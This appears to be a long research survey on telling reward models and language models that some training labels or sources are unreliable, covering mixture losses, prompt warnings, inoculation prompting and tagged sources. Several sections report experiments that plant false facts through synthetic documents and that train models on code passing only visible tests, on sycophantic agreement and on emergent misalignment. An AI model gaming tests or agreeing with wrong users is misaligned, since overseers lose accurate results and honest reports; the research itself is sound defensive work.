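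One type of warning, which Blank and Launay call enlightenment, stood out. The experimenter explains, before the memory test, that the study planted false details and why. No significant misinformation effect remained in the three papers that used this method. But three papers are not many, and the advantage over other warnings fell just short of significance under more cautious assumptions. Blank and Launay suggest that the explanation helps people realize they may remember two contradictory details, so they look for both and consider where each came from. It may also make them more willing to cooperate.

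Enlightenment is seldom possible outside a laboratory, since it requires someone who knows that the errors exist and how they arose. Police officers and developers can usually give only the first warning on the list, that errors are possible. That kind of warning can still help witnesses. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, people who had experienced several similar events were warned that other people's reports might not match the event and reminded to rely on their own memory. This made them less likely to accept false details in a recognition test.

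### What carries over to a reward model

Several of the human failings have no counterpart in a training loss. People struggled to ignore the 50% agent, perhaps because they were keeping track of too many things at once. If a developer sets ε to 0.5 in the mixture loss, the factor 1 − 2ε becomes zero and the label has no effect. People may also accept good news from a liar because they want it to be true, but this motive doesn't apply to a reward model. A witness can't erase a sentence after reading it, but a developer who learns that a label is false can delete it and retrain the model from the beginning. A language model that reads the warning as text is different because it may not apply a stated error rate as exactly as a formula does.

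The headline readers and most of the witnesses learned only that some information was or might be false, so each had to guess how much. A developer who writes a warning into the loss must instead give the model a specific error rate, ε. The developer has to estimate that rate and may get it wrong.

A reward model trained with a general error rate also lacks information about which labels are false. The rate is the same for every label, so the mixture loss can distinguish between labels only by the model's margin.

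To calculate how much this matters, we assume that ε = 0.2 and that the model has correctly learned the gap between two responses. Trust is the probability that the mixture loss assigns to a label being accurate, averaged separately over labels that match the rater's choice and labels that were flipped.

| Gap between the responses | Trust in accurate labels | Trust in flipped labels | Discrimination |
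|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 points |
| 1 | 83.0% | 68.2% | 14.8 points |
| 3 | 94.9% | 20.5% | 74.4 points |

When the gap is zero, the model is like a reader who has no idea which headlines are true, and a general warning lowers its trust in every label from 100% to 80%. When the gap is 3, the model is more like a witness who remembers the event clearly, and the same warning barely lowers its trust in accurate labels but removes most of its trust in flipped ones.

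The comparison also shows when the warning would backfire. If raters' shared bias has taught the model a gap of 3 in the wrong direction, the two trust figures in the last row swap, so the model gives flipped labels about 95% of their full weight and accurate ones 20%. A witness has a memory that formed before the misleading account, but a reward model usually has nothing similar, because it learns which response is better from the same labels it is warned to doubt. Carefully checked labels could serve the same purpose as the witness's memory, provided they don't share the raters' bias.

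Telling witnesses how the false details had been introduced seemed to help more than telling them that false details existed. This suggests another remedy for reward models, though the parallel is loose. The developer can write the suspected cause of the errors into the loss, as in the earlier example with a separate term for raters who always choose the longer response. But this requires the developer to know how the errors came about, as the experimenter who planted the false details did.

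## Telling a language model in its prompt that a source is unreliable

When the judge is a language model that follows written instructions, a developer can warn it in the prompt that a source is unreliable, without changing a loss or retraining. But while a loss applies ε by formula, the judge has to infer from the warning how much to discount a label. Small models do this badly, and large models do it well only under some conditions.

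### Where the warning would go

Such a judge is also called a generative reward model. In the prompt that Lambert reproduces, the judge reads a user's question and two responses, writes a short explanation, and then answers A or B for the better response, or C for a tie.

A developer can also put past judgments in the prompt as worked examples. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) formats each example as a question, two responses and a line headed "Ground-truth Verdict". Its prompt asks a language model to write small judging programs, but the format would also suit a model that judges responses directly. The heading presents every past label as certain, with no warning that some may be wrong.

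A warning could go in the instructions ("about one in five of the example verdicts is wrong"), beside a single example ("this rater is right 70% of the time"), or beside someone else's verdict on the comparison the judge is about to decide. Most of the experiments resemble the last case. Researchers give a model a question and someone's answer to it, describe the source, and measure how far the model moves towards that answer.

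### Hints with a stated accuracy

Guo and colleagues tested whether models shift their answers by the right amount. They gave small Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models four-choice exam questions with a hint from a predictor. The prompt included the predictor's accuracy r, said that it otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, and named the option it had picked. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and the researchers ran each hinted prompt 200 times to measure how often the models chose the hinted option.

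Suppose the hint names option D. If D is correct, the predictor names it with probability r. If another option is correct, the predictor names D with probability (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, the hint should therefore change the log-odds of D by

ln(3r / (1 − r))

whatever the model believed beforehand. With two responses instead of four options, this becomes the familiar ln(r / (1 − r)). At r = 25%, the hint is no better than a random guess and should have no effect. Below 25%, it should count against the option it names.

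| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

Raising the predictor's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds of choosing the hinted option, but it added only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. Without a hint, both models chose that option about 49% of the time. With a hint from a predictor no better than chance, Qwen chose it 85% of the time and Gemma 72%. Even when the predictor's stated accuracy was 0%, which rules the option out, both models chose it more than 70% of the time.

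Solving the formula for r gives the accuracy that would justify each shift. Gemma responded to the 5% predictor as if it were right 60% of the time, and to the 95% predictor as if it were right 69% of the time. Qwen responded to the same two predictors as if they were right 81% and 95% of the time. Its response to the 95% predictor was almost exactly right, but this was probably luck, because it gave far too much weight to all the weaker predictors. When the stated accuracy was 75%, Qwen gave the predictor too much weight and Gemma gave it too little.

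Both models lowered their belief in an option when the prompt said that a professor thinks the answer is *not* that option, with shifts of −3.1 and −1.5. A low number did not have the same effect.

The shifts did follow Bayes' rule in one respect, since on average they were about the same size whether the model started out doubtful or fairly confident. But they varied widely between questions, and when "my dog thinks the answer is" worked well on a question, "my friend thinks" usually did too. The correlation was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.89 for Gemma, so part of a hint's effect came from the question rather than from information in the prompt about the source.

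Guo and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could have caused this. If training gives a reward R for choosing the hinted answer, the best achievable model adds R/β to that answer's log-odds regardless of the source's accuracy, where β again sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. When they trained a tiny transformer with equal rewards for following hints from an informative source and a useless one, the useless source came to have a substantial effect on its answers. However, they chose the point in training where the results most resembled those of the language models, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused the behavior in real models.

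### Calling the source untrustworthy

Describing a source's motives worked better than stating a low accuracy. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift was 0.44 for both models, though it should have been zero or negative. An ordinary hint from a dog produced shifts of 2.40 for Qwen and 2.08 for Gemma, and one from a professor produced shifts of 3.86 and 3.42. In some of the reasoning Guo and colleagues reproduce, the model rejects the answer because of who suggested it, and in other cases it treats the suggestion as an instruction.

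They also tested something close to a general warning. They placed the hint in a mock excerpt from a question-and-answer website, then added a sentence to warn the model that the excerpt was untrusted and that it should not rely on the excerpt's answer.

| Hint | Shift without warning | Shift with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, professor | 3.67 | 1.71 |
| Qwen, dog | 2.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, professor | 3.60 | 2.06 |
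| Gemma, dog | 3.18 | 1.63 |

The warning removed about half of the effect (43% to 53%). A model that obeyed it would have shown no shift. With the warning, the professor's hint was still about as persuasive as a dog's hint without the website or the warning, which shifted Qwen's answers to the same questions by 2.23 and Gemma's by 1.91.

Almost all the hints in this test were wrong, 188 of 200 for Qwen and all 200 for Gemma. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the warning helped the models tell right hints from wrong ones or only made them less responsive to hints. A study that shows people only false headlines has the same limitation.

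A milder way to signal doubt is to present information as hearsay. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a statement was before and after they read a sentence that supported or weakened it. The sentence came after either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". New information moved the probabilities by 16 to 29 points in the right direction. In 13 of the 15 model setups, the hearsay wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points. It also made some models move their probabilities in the wrong direction more often, which a simple discount should not do. The prompt gave no accuracy for "someone", so these results can't show whether the reduction was too large or too small.

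### Larger models

The models in the hint experiments had only 2 to 4 billion parameters. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four much stronger ones: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They took questions that a model answered correctly and added a source's claim that a plausible wrong answer was correct, along with the percentage of earlier questions the source had answered correctly. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as that percentage rose. They were right to trust more accurate sources more, but adoption rates alone don't show whether they adjusted by the right amount.

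Shapira and colleagues also tested whether more skeptical models are harder to correct. They added questions that the model had first answered wrongly, now paired with a claim for the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's claims 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the claims instead, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was harder to mislead, but also harder to correct. Instructions against deferring to the user also made the models less likely to follow the credible source, which the instructions didn't mention, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87). Similarly, the general warning about false headlines also reduced people's trust in true ones.

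The best results come from an artificial puzzle. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, asked models for the probability of a hidden yes-or-no state, given three reports from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt gave this figure and how much reports from the same source shared errors, so every puzzle had an exact answer.

Three agreeing reports from one source count as three if their errors are independent and as one if they are copies. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they count as 1.27 reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both at a low reasoning setting, gave the reports a weight of 1.27. Two smaller models that ran without reasoning were far off. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the reports a weight of 2.18, and GPT-6 Luna gave them 0.78. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of reasoning.

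This is encouraging for a judge combining verdicts from raters with a shared bias, because strong models can evidently account for shared errors once they know how common those errors are. But developers seldom know that. The models in the puzzle also had no opinion of their own about the hidden state, and no report was more persuasive than another, whereas a flipped preference label may favor a response that sounds convincing.

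Shao and colleagues also tested a wrong instruction by telling the models to count only one report from each source. This is correct when the reports are copies, but it discards evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first, and all six reports are independent and favor yes. The correct probability of yes is 97.6%, but counting one report per source gives 77.5%. With independent errors, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 puzzles, and their answers became less accurate. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 and became slightly more accurate. Estimating the error rate correctly therefore matters more when the judge is better at applying the rate it is given.

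### Asking the model to reason about reliability

A model may have information that a source is unreliable and still fail to use it. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for numbers, such as the share of Americans who held some opinion in 1973, then told them that a named news site gave a certain figure and asked again. In nearly 670,000 trials, how much the models revised their answers was almost unrelated to the site's reliability, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.06. Larger and newer models were better at recognizing claims that would bring their answers closer to the truth, but no better at weighing sources. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, so current models may do better.

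Asking the models to rate each site before revising their answers helped. Their ratings correlated with published ratings at 0.41, so they had some idea which sites were reliable. The size of their revisions correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, so they left a lot of this knowledge unused. If the prompt stated a source's accuracy, a model wouldn't need to know the source's reputation, but it would still have to apply the stated figure.

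Prompting the models to weigh the old belief against the new evidence in Bayesian fashion made them pay more attention to reliability, but they also revised too much overall and more often abandoned correct answers. The tests measured only how much a site's reputation affected the models. Trusting the more reputable sites couldn't have made the answers more accurate, because the researchers assigned true and false figures to the sites at random.

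Written calculation works better when the model has figures to calculate with. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as totals for heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how much weight the models gave the old ones. The old tosses should have counted as 64 in either form, but they counted as 20 to 53 when the prompt listed them and as 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. Models with up to 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than those with 8 billion. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the old totals, added the new tosses and answered from the sum. The old tosses then counted as 58 to 67 in both forms.

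Li and colleagues also had a source report the coin's chance of heads, and told the models that the source's past accuracy was 95% or 55%. A sensible reader would rely less on the 55% source and drop its claim if the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3-32B did both. Two of the others are nearly the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference.

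This suggests that a judge may weigh "this rater was right on 51 of 64 checked comparisons" differently from a list of the 64 results, and that it should write out the calculation before giving a verdict. Reasoning in general is not enough, because the small models that trusted a dog also reasoned before they answered, and some of that reasoning tried to justify trusting the dog.

A developer can also account for reliability with a formula outside the model. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested this on an AI agent's memory, where the system has to decide which of several conflicting statements is currently true. A Bayesian formula that assumed the same reliability for every statement scored 67.1, compared with 73.5 for always accepting the latest statement. With a separate reliability for each source, the formula scored 100, against 74.3 for the latest statement. A language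 model that read all the statements itself scored 83 on conflicts between sources of different reliability. These scores come from the paper's own benchmark and depend on confident statements usually being true. The formula failed in a version where the confident statements were false.

### Worked examples with wrong labels

Language models can learn a task from a few labeled examples in the prompt, but wrong labels interfere with this. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave three models that are small by current standards ten examples each and flipped some of the labels. When Mistral-7B identified hate speech using the labeled examples most similar to each tweet, its accuracy fell from 74.6% with no added flips to 67.5% with 20% of labels flipped and 57.5% with half flipped.

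Kang and colleagues also tried warning the model about specific labels. A classifier trained on a small set of clean labels marked each example's label as "high" or "low" confidence. Another method used the same clean labels to train a model that corrected the examples before they went into the prompt. The table shows how accurately GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, recognized paraphrases.

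| Labels flipped | No help | Confidence marked | Labels corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.4 | 78.2 | 78.4 |
| 20% | 75.5 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| 30% | 67.9 | 70.8 | 77.2 |
| 40% | 47.8 | 53.4 | 75.5 |

The marks helped only when many labels were wrong, and they recovered a small part of what correcting the labels recovered. On a sentiment task, however, they improved accuracy by 1.6 points even with no flipped labels, so not all of their benefit came from exposing errors. GPT-Neo is weak by today's standards, and a current model might make better use of the marks.

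Models can also learn to tolerate errors without a warning. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained small transformers to infer a linear function from examples. The transformers were robust to moderate random noise in the labels but not to large amounts. Training them on noisy examples made them more robust to large amounts. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), transformers trained on a synthetic classification task answered new queries correctly even when 40% of the labels in their context were flipped. Both results depend on the errors being random and the rule being simple enough to infer despite them.

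Errors that follow a pattern do more damage. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, studied commercial models that read a text and return a probability for each of several options, as a judge does for two responses. Each prompt included labeled examples similar to the text. When 30% of the labels in the example pool were wrong, each naming an option easily confused with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.0 points on the main model, Jev, and by an average of 12.6 points on six others. Four of those six then did worse than with no examples. On Jev, wrong labels that all named the same option lowered accuracy by about 13 points more than wrong labels spread over several options.

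No one appears to have published a test in which a generative reward model is told that some of its example verdicts are wrong. The hint experiments can't replace such a test, because a hint is about the question being answered, and the model can compare it with its own answer. A wrong example verdict is about a different comparison and can distort the standard that the reward model applies to everything else.

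Such a warning could help a judge infer the right standard from verdicts that contain errors. Suppose a judge reads ten verdicts and considers two equally plausible standards, one favoring brief answers and the other detailed ones, that disagree on every example. Seven verdicts fit the first standard and three fit the second. If the judge treats all ten as correct, it has to reject both standards and look for a stranger rule that fits every verdict. If it instead assumes independent errors at a rate of 20%, it would be 99.6% sure of the first standard, and at a rate of 40% it would still be 84% sure. The exact rate matters less here than knowing that there are errors. But if the raters behind those seven verdicts shared a bias, the same warning would make the judge confident in the wrong standard.

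Until somebody runs the test, a developer who can check the examples has better options than a warning. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, correcting the labels worked far better than marking them as doubtful. On Jev, Bodner found that deleting examples lowered the score by about 13 points less than leaving them in with wrong labels. A prompt has room for only a few examples, so checking all of them usually takes little work.

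## Putting the warning into the training examples

A warning in a prompt affects a language model only while the model is reading it. A developer could instead put the warning in the training text and leave it out when the model is in use. Researchers have tried this with false documents, flawed answers and biased rewards, mostly on language models that write responses rather than on reward models.

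### What a training step does with a warning

A language model learns from text by predicting each word from the words before it. If it gives the actual next word a probability of p, the loss is −ln p and the push towards that word is 1 − p. Suppose a document contains the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, and the model gives "450" a probability of 5%, so the push is 0.95. If the document opens with a line stating that its contents are false, training still makes "450" more likely, because it is still the next word and the loss doesn't reverse the push when earlier words deny the claim.

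The warning can still matter in two ways, though neither is guaranteed. If the model already treats the warning as a reason to expect the false claim, p starts higher and the model has less to learn. At p = 60%, the push falls to 0.40. The model may also learn to make the claim only after such a warning, and so seldom make it without one.

### Documents marked as false

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false facts to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated it as true, and mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from the absurd (gravity weakens with the cube of distance) to the plausible (a golfer turned down a move to a rival league).

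In one version, every document opened with a line saying it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the opening also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both warnings reduced belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others. Yet when the researchers asked the models whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and recognized that the documents were false.

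Slocum and colleagues did prevent the belief with a different instruction. They began each training conversation by telling the model that a set of claims was false and that it should pretend they were true. When they removed this instruction after training, the model didn't believe the claims, whether plausible or absurd. When they only noted in the conversations that the claims were false, the model still believed the plausible ones. The instruction to pretend only partly worked when they put it at the top of documents instead of conversations.

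Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction made the model play a role, and that training changed the role instead of the model's ordinary beliefs. Predictability alone can't explain the result. An instruction to pretend may make the false answers easy to predict, leaving little to learn, but the detailed disclaimer also revealed what the document would claim and didn't have the same effect.

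The same paper tested something closer to a general warning. Before teaching a model the false facts, the researchers trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post describing the method, to teach it that developers sometimes plant false documents. This didn't reduce belief in the planted facts. Telling an already trained model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense reduced belief only slightly.

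These conditions made it hard for a warning to work, because thousands of documents repeated each falsehood and none of the planted documents contradicted it. In a preference dataset, by contrast, most labels are usually right.

### Asking for the flaw

The instruction to pretend resembles inoculation prompting. The developer trains the model on examples that include an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior, then leaves that instruction out when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which every training response is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts include the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answers in capital letters but in English.

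In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings, all using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses.

| Model | Training responses | Flaw they could teach | Instruction during training, in short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2, 7B | Solutions to coding problems | Passing only the visible test | Write code that works only on this test |
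| Llama 3, 8B | Scores for restaurant reviews | Scoring a review higher if it mentions ambiance | Reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment |
| Gemma, 2B | Math answers to users who were always right | Agreeing with users who are wrong | Behave as if the user's solution is correct |
| Qwen 2, 7B | Persuasive but rude Reddit replies | Rudeness | Write a very mean reply |

Every training solution in the coding test was a cheat, but with two of the four instructions, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before. In the review test, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Most instructions in the math test made the model agree less with wrong users, though changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit. Four of five instructions reduced rudeness more than training normally and asking for good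 behavior afterwards.

The review test comes closest to reward modeling, because the model read a text and gave it a score. Wichers and colleagues selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4 and the rest had 0, 1 or 2. Each score was accurate, but training on this selection taught the model a false rule that reviews mentioning ambiance score higher. Instructions worked better when they specified which reviews scored higher, and when they described the pattern rather than ordering the model to follow it. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

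The paper sketches a formula for when the method should work:

change in the flaw = k × (level in the training data − level the instruction already produces)

The change on the left is measured without the instruction. The factor k is the share of what the model learns with the instruction that carries over to ordinary use. Suppose a model shows a flaw in 10% of its responses, the training data shows it in 80%, and k is 1. If the instruction alone raises the rate to 70%, training adds only 10 points, and the finished model shows the flaw 20% of the time. If the instruction has no effect on the untrained model, training adds 70 points, just as it would without the instruction.

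The formula suggests trying out instructions on the untrained model first. In four of five cases, instructions that brought out more of the flaw before training also tended to work better during it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was the Qwen coding test. None of the instructions made that model cheat before training, yet they still worked much better than unrelated instructions. The formula can't explain this, but perhaps the model learned the connection between the instruction and the cheating early in training.

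The original idea behind the method was closer to an honest warning. In a comment on the online post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project recalls a theory that the instructions worked by matching what training rewarded. The commenter now thinks they work by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training does not strengthen the bad behavior. If so, an accurate description of the data's flaws helps only to the extent that it makes the model show those flaws.

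### Explaining a preference label away

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, extend this reasoning to preference labels. They describe an instruction that asks for a flaw as "explaining away" the flaw: once the instruction accounts for it, the model needn't treat it as something people prefer. They derive a DPO loss of the form

loss = −ln σ(d + a)

where d is the usual margin. To get a, the developer measures how much the instruction raises the log-probability of the preferred response, subtracts the same figure for the other response, and multiplies by a chosen strength. The push towards the label is now σ(−(d + a)).

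Suppose the instruction is "write a long answer" and the model still scores both responses equally, so d = 0. If the label favors the longer response, a = 2 and the push falls from 0.5 to 0.12. If the label favors the shorter response, a = −2 and the push rises to 0.88. Labels that go against the suspected bias therefore have more effect on training.

This could correct the bias in the earlier example, where the standard loss scored the longer response 0.85 higher even when the shorter one was better. With an offset of 2, training settles where the longer response's lead plus 2 equals 0.85, so the lead is −1.15 and the shorter response scores higher. Any offset above 0.85 would give the right order. As with a separate term for biased raters, the correction does harm if people really prefer the longer responses.

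The warning "Some of these labels are wrong" shouldn't lead a language model to assign a higher probability to one response than the other. The offset a would therefore be about zero for every label, which leaves the standard loss.

Bhalla and colleagues tested inoculation and several other methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They altered 5% of the examples in both supervised training and DPO to favor a trait, such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. In DPO, the preferred response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. Inoculation during DPO substantially reduced the traits, though by different amounts. For real formatting habits, such as bold text and emoji, the most consistent methods were removing the relevant words from training and subtracting a score for the habit from the reward.

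The method doesn't transfer directly to a conventional reward model. The model's scoring layer is untrained at the start, so an instruction to favor long answers has no meaningful effect on the scores. A developer could compute a with an ordinary language model and add it to the reward model's margin, or inoculate a judge that gives its verdicts in words. Both are untested extensions of the work on DPO.

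### Whether any fixed prompt would do

In inoculation, the training prompt names a flaw, but it also differs from the prompt the model sees in use. The model might therefore tie everything it learns to the training prompt, whatever that prompt contains. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. In the formula above, it would lower k for good and bad traits alike.

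They repeated seven experiments from the two inoculation papers and added irrelevant prompts, such as the fact that honey never spoils. The irrelevant prompts suppressed at least one trait in most of the setups where the results were clear, in some cases as much as an inoculation prompt did. In an experiment that trained models to speak French and be playful, the instruction to be playful suppressed the French as well. When they used thousands of rewordings, so that no fixed phrase marked the training data, most of the French came back and only a little of the playfulness did. In most other setups, though, the rewordings also brought back much of the unwanted trait.

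A comment under a post by Alex Mallen, who worked on the paper by Wichers and colleagues, reports a similar result from Alex Cloud. Cloud found that a random string worked about as well as an inoculation prompt at preventing emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad behavior starts to misbehave in general. But when the inoculation prompt was present, the model misbehaved more than if it had trained on the same data without any prompt.

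Irrelevant prompts explain only part of the effect. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models, and that prompts asking for the bad trait reduced it more than placebo prompts did. Riché and Warncke themselves think genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method works well. Their experiments used one run per condition, so the size of the prompt effect in any single setup is uncertain.

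Developers risk mistaking conditionalization for a successful warning. If a model trained with the sentence "some of these answers are wrong" shows less of a flaw when that sentence is removed, it may have learned less of everything, including what the developer wanted to teach it.

### Side effects and failures

An instruction has to bring out the flaw, but models often refuse to follow it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts often failed to make the untrained model give bad medical advice or misbehave more generally, possibly because the model rejected harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one prompt and kept the one that told the model to play a wicked advisor.

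The warning may work poorly against flattery, one of the biases raters tend to share. A model can stop agreeing with a user's wrong answer without giving the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the math test to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake.

Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six models became more willing to show the flaw on request. In preliminary experiments, the effect of inoculation seemed to weaken with longer training. Inoculation on clean data did not significantly reduce task performance, but one model became worse at following instructions.

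Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied datasets in which most examples contain both a wanted and an unwanted trait. After ordinary inoculation, the unwanted trait still appeared under prompts that didn't ask for it, and the model learned less of the wanted one. They instead inoculate everything except a small set of examples known to be clean. The clean examples get a variety of ordinary prompts and are repeated until they make up a quarter of the training. With 5% of examples clean, this reduced leakage of the unwanted trait in all six setups and preserved more of the wanted trait on average.

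Letting flawed examples into the clean set substantially increased the leakage, while inoculating clean examples by mistake made little difference to it. A developer using this method should therefore accept only examples that are very likely to be clean, even if few qualify. But to choose them, the developer needs to know which examples are likely to be clean, and a general warning doesn't provide that information.

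### Tags that gain a meaning in training

A warning doesn't have to mean anything to the model at first. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) used Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, to show that a model can learn from experience which text to trust.

They gave famous people random aliases and trained the model on two kinds of text. The first was questions and answers about an alias, such as what "xyz" did for a living. The second was definitions that identified the person behind each alias, and each definition began with one of two tags made of random letters. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers and those with the second never did, so if a definition with the first tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers described a queen.

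The second stage contained definitions of new aliases but no questions. The model then answered questions about those aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The tags were meaningless strings, so the model must have learned in the first stage to learn more from definitions with that tag than from those with the other.

The effect was small but grew as the tags more reliably marked which definitions were true. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, a tag the model had never seen gave even better results than the reliable one. They couldn't explain this, but it suggests that the model had learned to discount definitions with the unreliable tag more than to favor those with the reliable one.

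For preference labels, the tag could be a rater's identity. In place of the questions and answers, the model would need other evidence about which raters are right, such as checked comparisons. The model can't learn what a warning means this way if every example carries the same one.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tag each training example with a plain-language description of the evaluator, then describe a better evaluator when the model is in use. They ran two small trials, each with a control group that received the same descriptions in shuffled order.

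In the first, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on political articles with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. When the model had correct labels in training and was given the label "unbiased" afterwards, 64.8% of its answers were even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled ones. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted data. The model that judged the answers came from the same family as the one that wrote the articles, which may have affected the scores.

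The second trial used reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The label described how easily the evaluator was swayed. The researchers then tested the model with a label for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all.

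| Training | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine runs. With correct labels, the model learned to follow the label in six runs and remained as inclined to agree as before in the other three. The reward also made the task easier than it may sound, because honesty already received a higher reward than agreement whenever s was below 1, and the labels indicated when that was the case. The model had to extend a pattern it had seen rather than learn honesty from feedback that always penalized it.

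The shuffled labels indicated that evaluators could be biased but gave no accurate information about the evaluator of any particular example, and they didn't help. This is imperfect evidence about general warnings, which would at least be accurate.

### A warning that names nothing

Inoculation specifies the flaw and the tags mark which examples to trust, but a sentence such as "some of these labels are wrong" does neither. No one appears to have published a test of such a sentence in reward model training. The closest work usually accounts for label reliability in the training method instead of the text. *REALM* (2026), for example, gives each annotator an expertise level, which is the probability that their label is right.

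Vague instructions have worked in one setting, reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own responses during training. Mallen notes that Anthropic got good results there with general inoculation prompts. He suggests that if a well-behaved model cheats after reading such a prompt, the prompt is probably the cause, so rewarding the cheating mainly strengthens the link between the prompt and cheating. In supervised training, someone else wrote the flawed response, and a prompt that doesn't mention the flaw can't explain it. In his example, an instruction to cheat on tests wouldn't stop a model from learning to insult users. This explanation is a hypothesis, and Mallen asks for experiments to test it.

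If he is right, a general warning should do little to help a reward model, because the model usually learns from a fixed set of responses and labels, and the raters made their mistakes before anyone added the warning.

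## Testing whether the warning helped

A developer can test a warning by training several models that differ only in the warning, then comparing them on labels that experts have checked. The comparison is harder if the warning is written into the loss, because that changes the size of the scores as well as their order. Wrong labels in the test can also hide an improvement or favor the worse model.

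### Matched training runs

The basic test needs four versions of the model:

1. the standard loss, with no warning
2. a loss that uses the estimated error rate ε
3. the same loss with a deliberately wrong rate, such as half or double the estimate
4. a separate weight for each pair

All four should start from the same model and use the same data in the same order. Luo and colleagues did this in their language model runs and repeated each run with three random seeds.

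The version with the wrong rate tests whether the value of ε matters. If ε = 0.4 works as well as an estimate of 0.2, the gain probably doesn't come from knowing the error rate. It may come from larger margins, which the unbiased correction produces whether or not the labels contain errors. A fifth version, with the standard loss but a tuned penalty β and training length, would test that explanation. Luo and colleagues used a very weak penalty on large weights in their simulations to avoid a similar problem. A strong penalty shrinks every estimate, so a loss that exaggerates the scale can appear to beat a model trained on correct labels.

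Each version also needs a similar amount of tuning for the comparison to be fair. With random flips, the average error of RW-DPO was 0.420 when Luo and colleagues chose among three settings and 0.381 when they chose among eighteen. The mixture loss had an error of 0.385, so which method won depended on how many settings they tried for RW-DPO.

The developer should choose settings on one clean set and report results on another. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), which compares ways of cleaning preference data, tries discarding 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data with one method and reports the best result. A developer who has to pick the share to discard in advance should expect a worse result.

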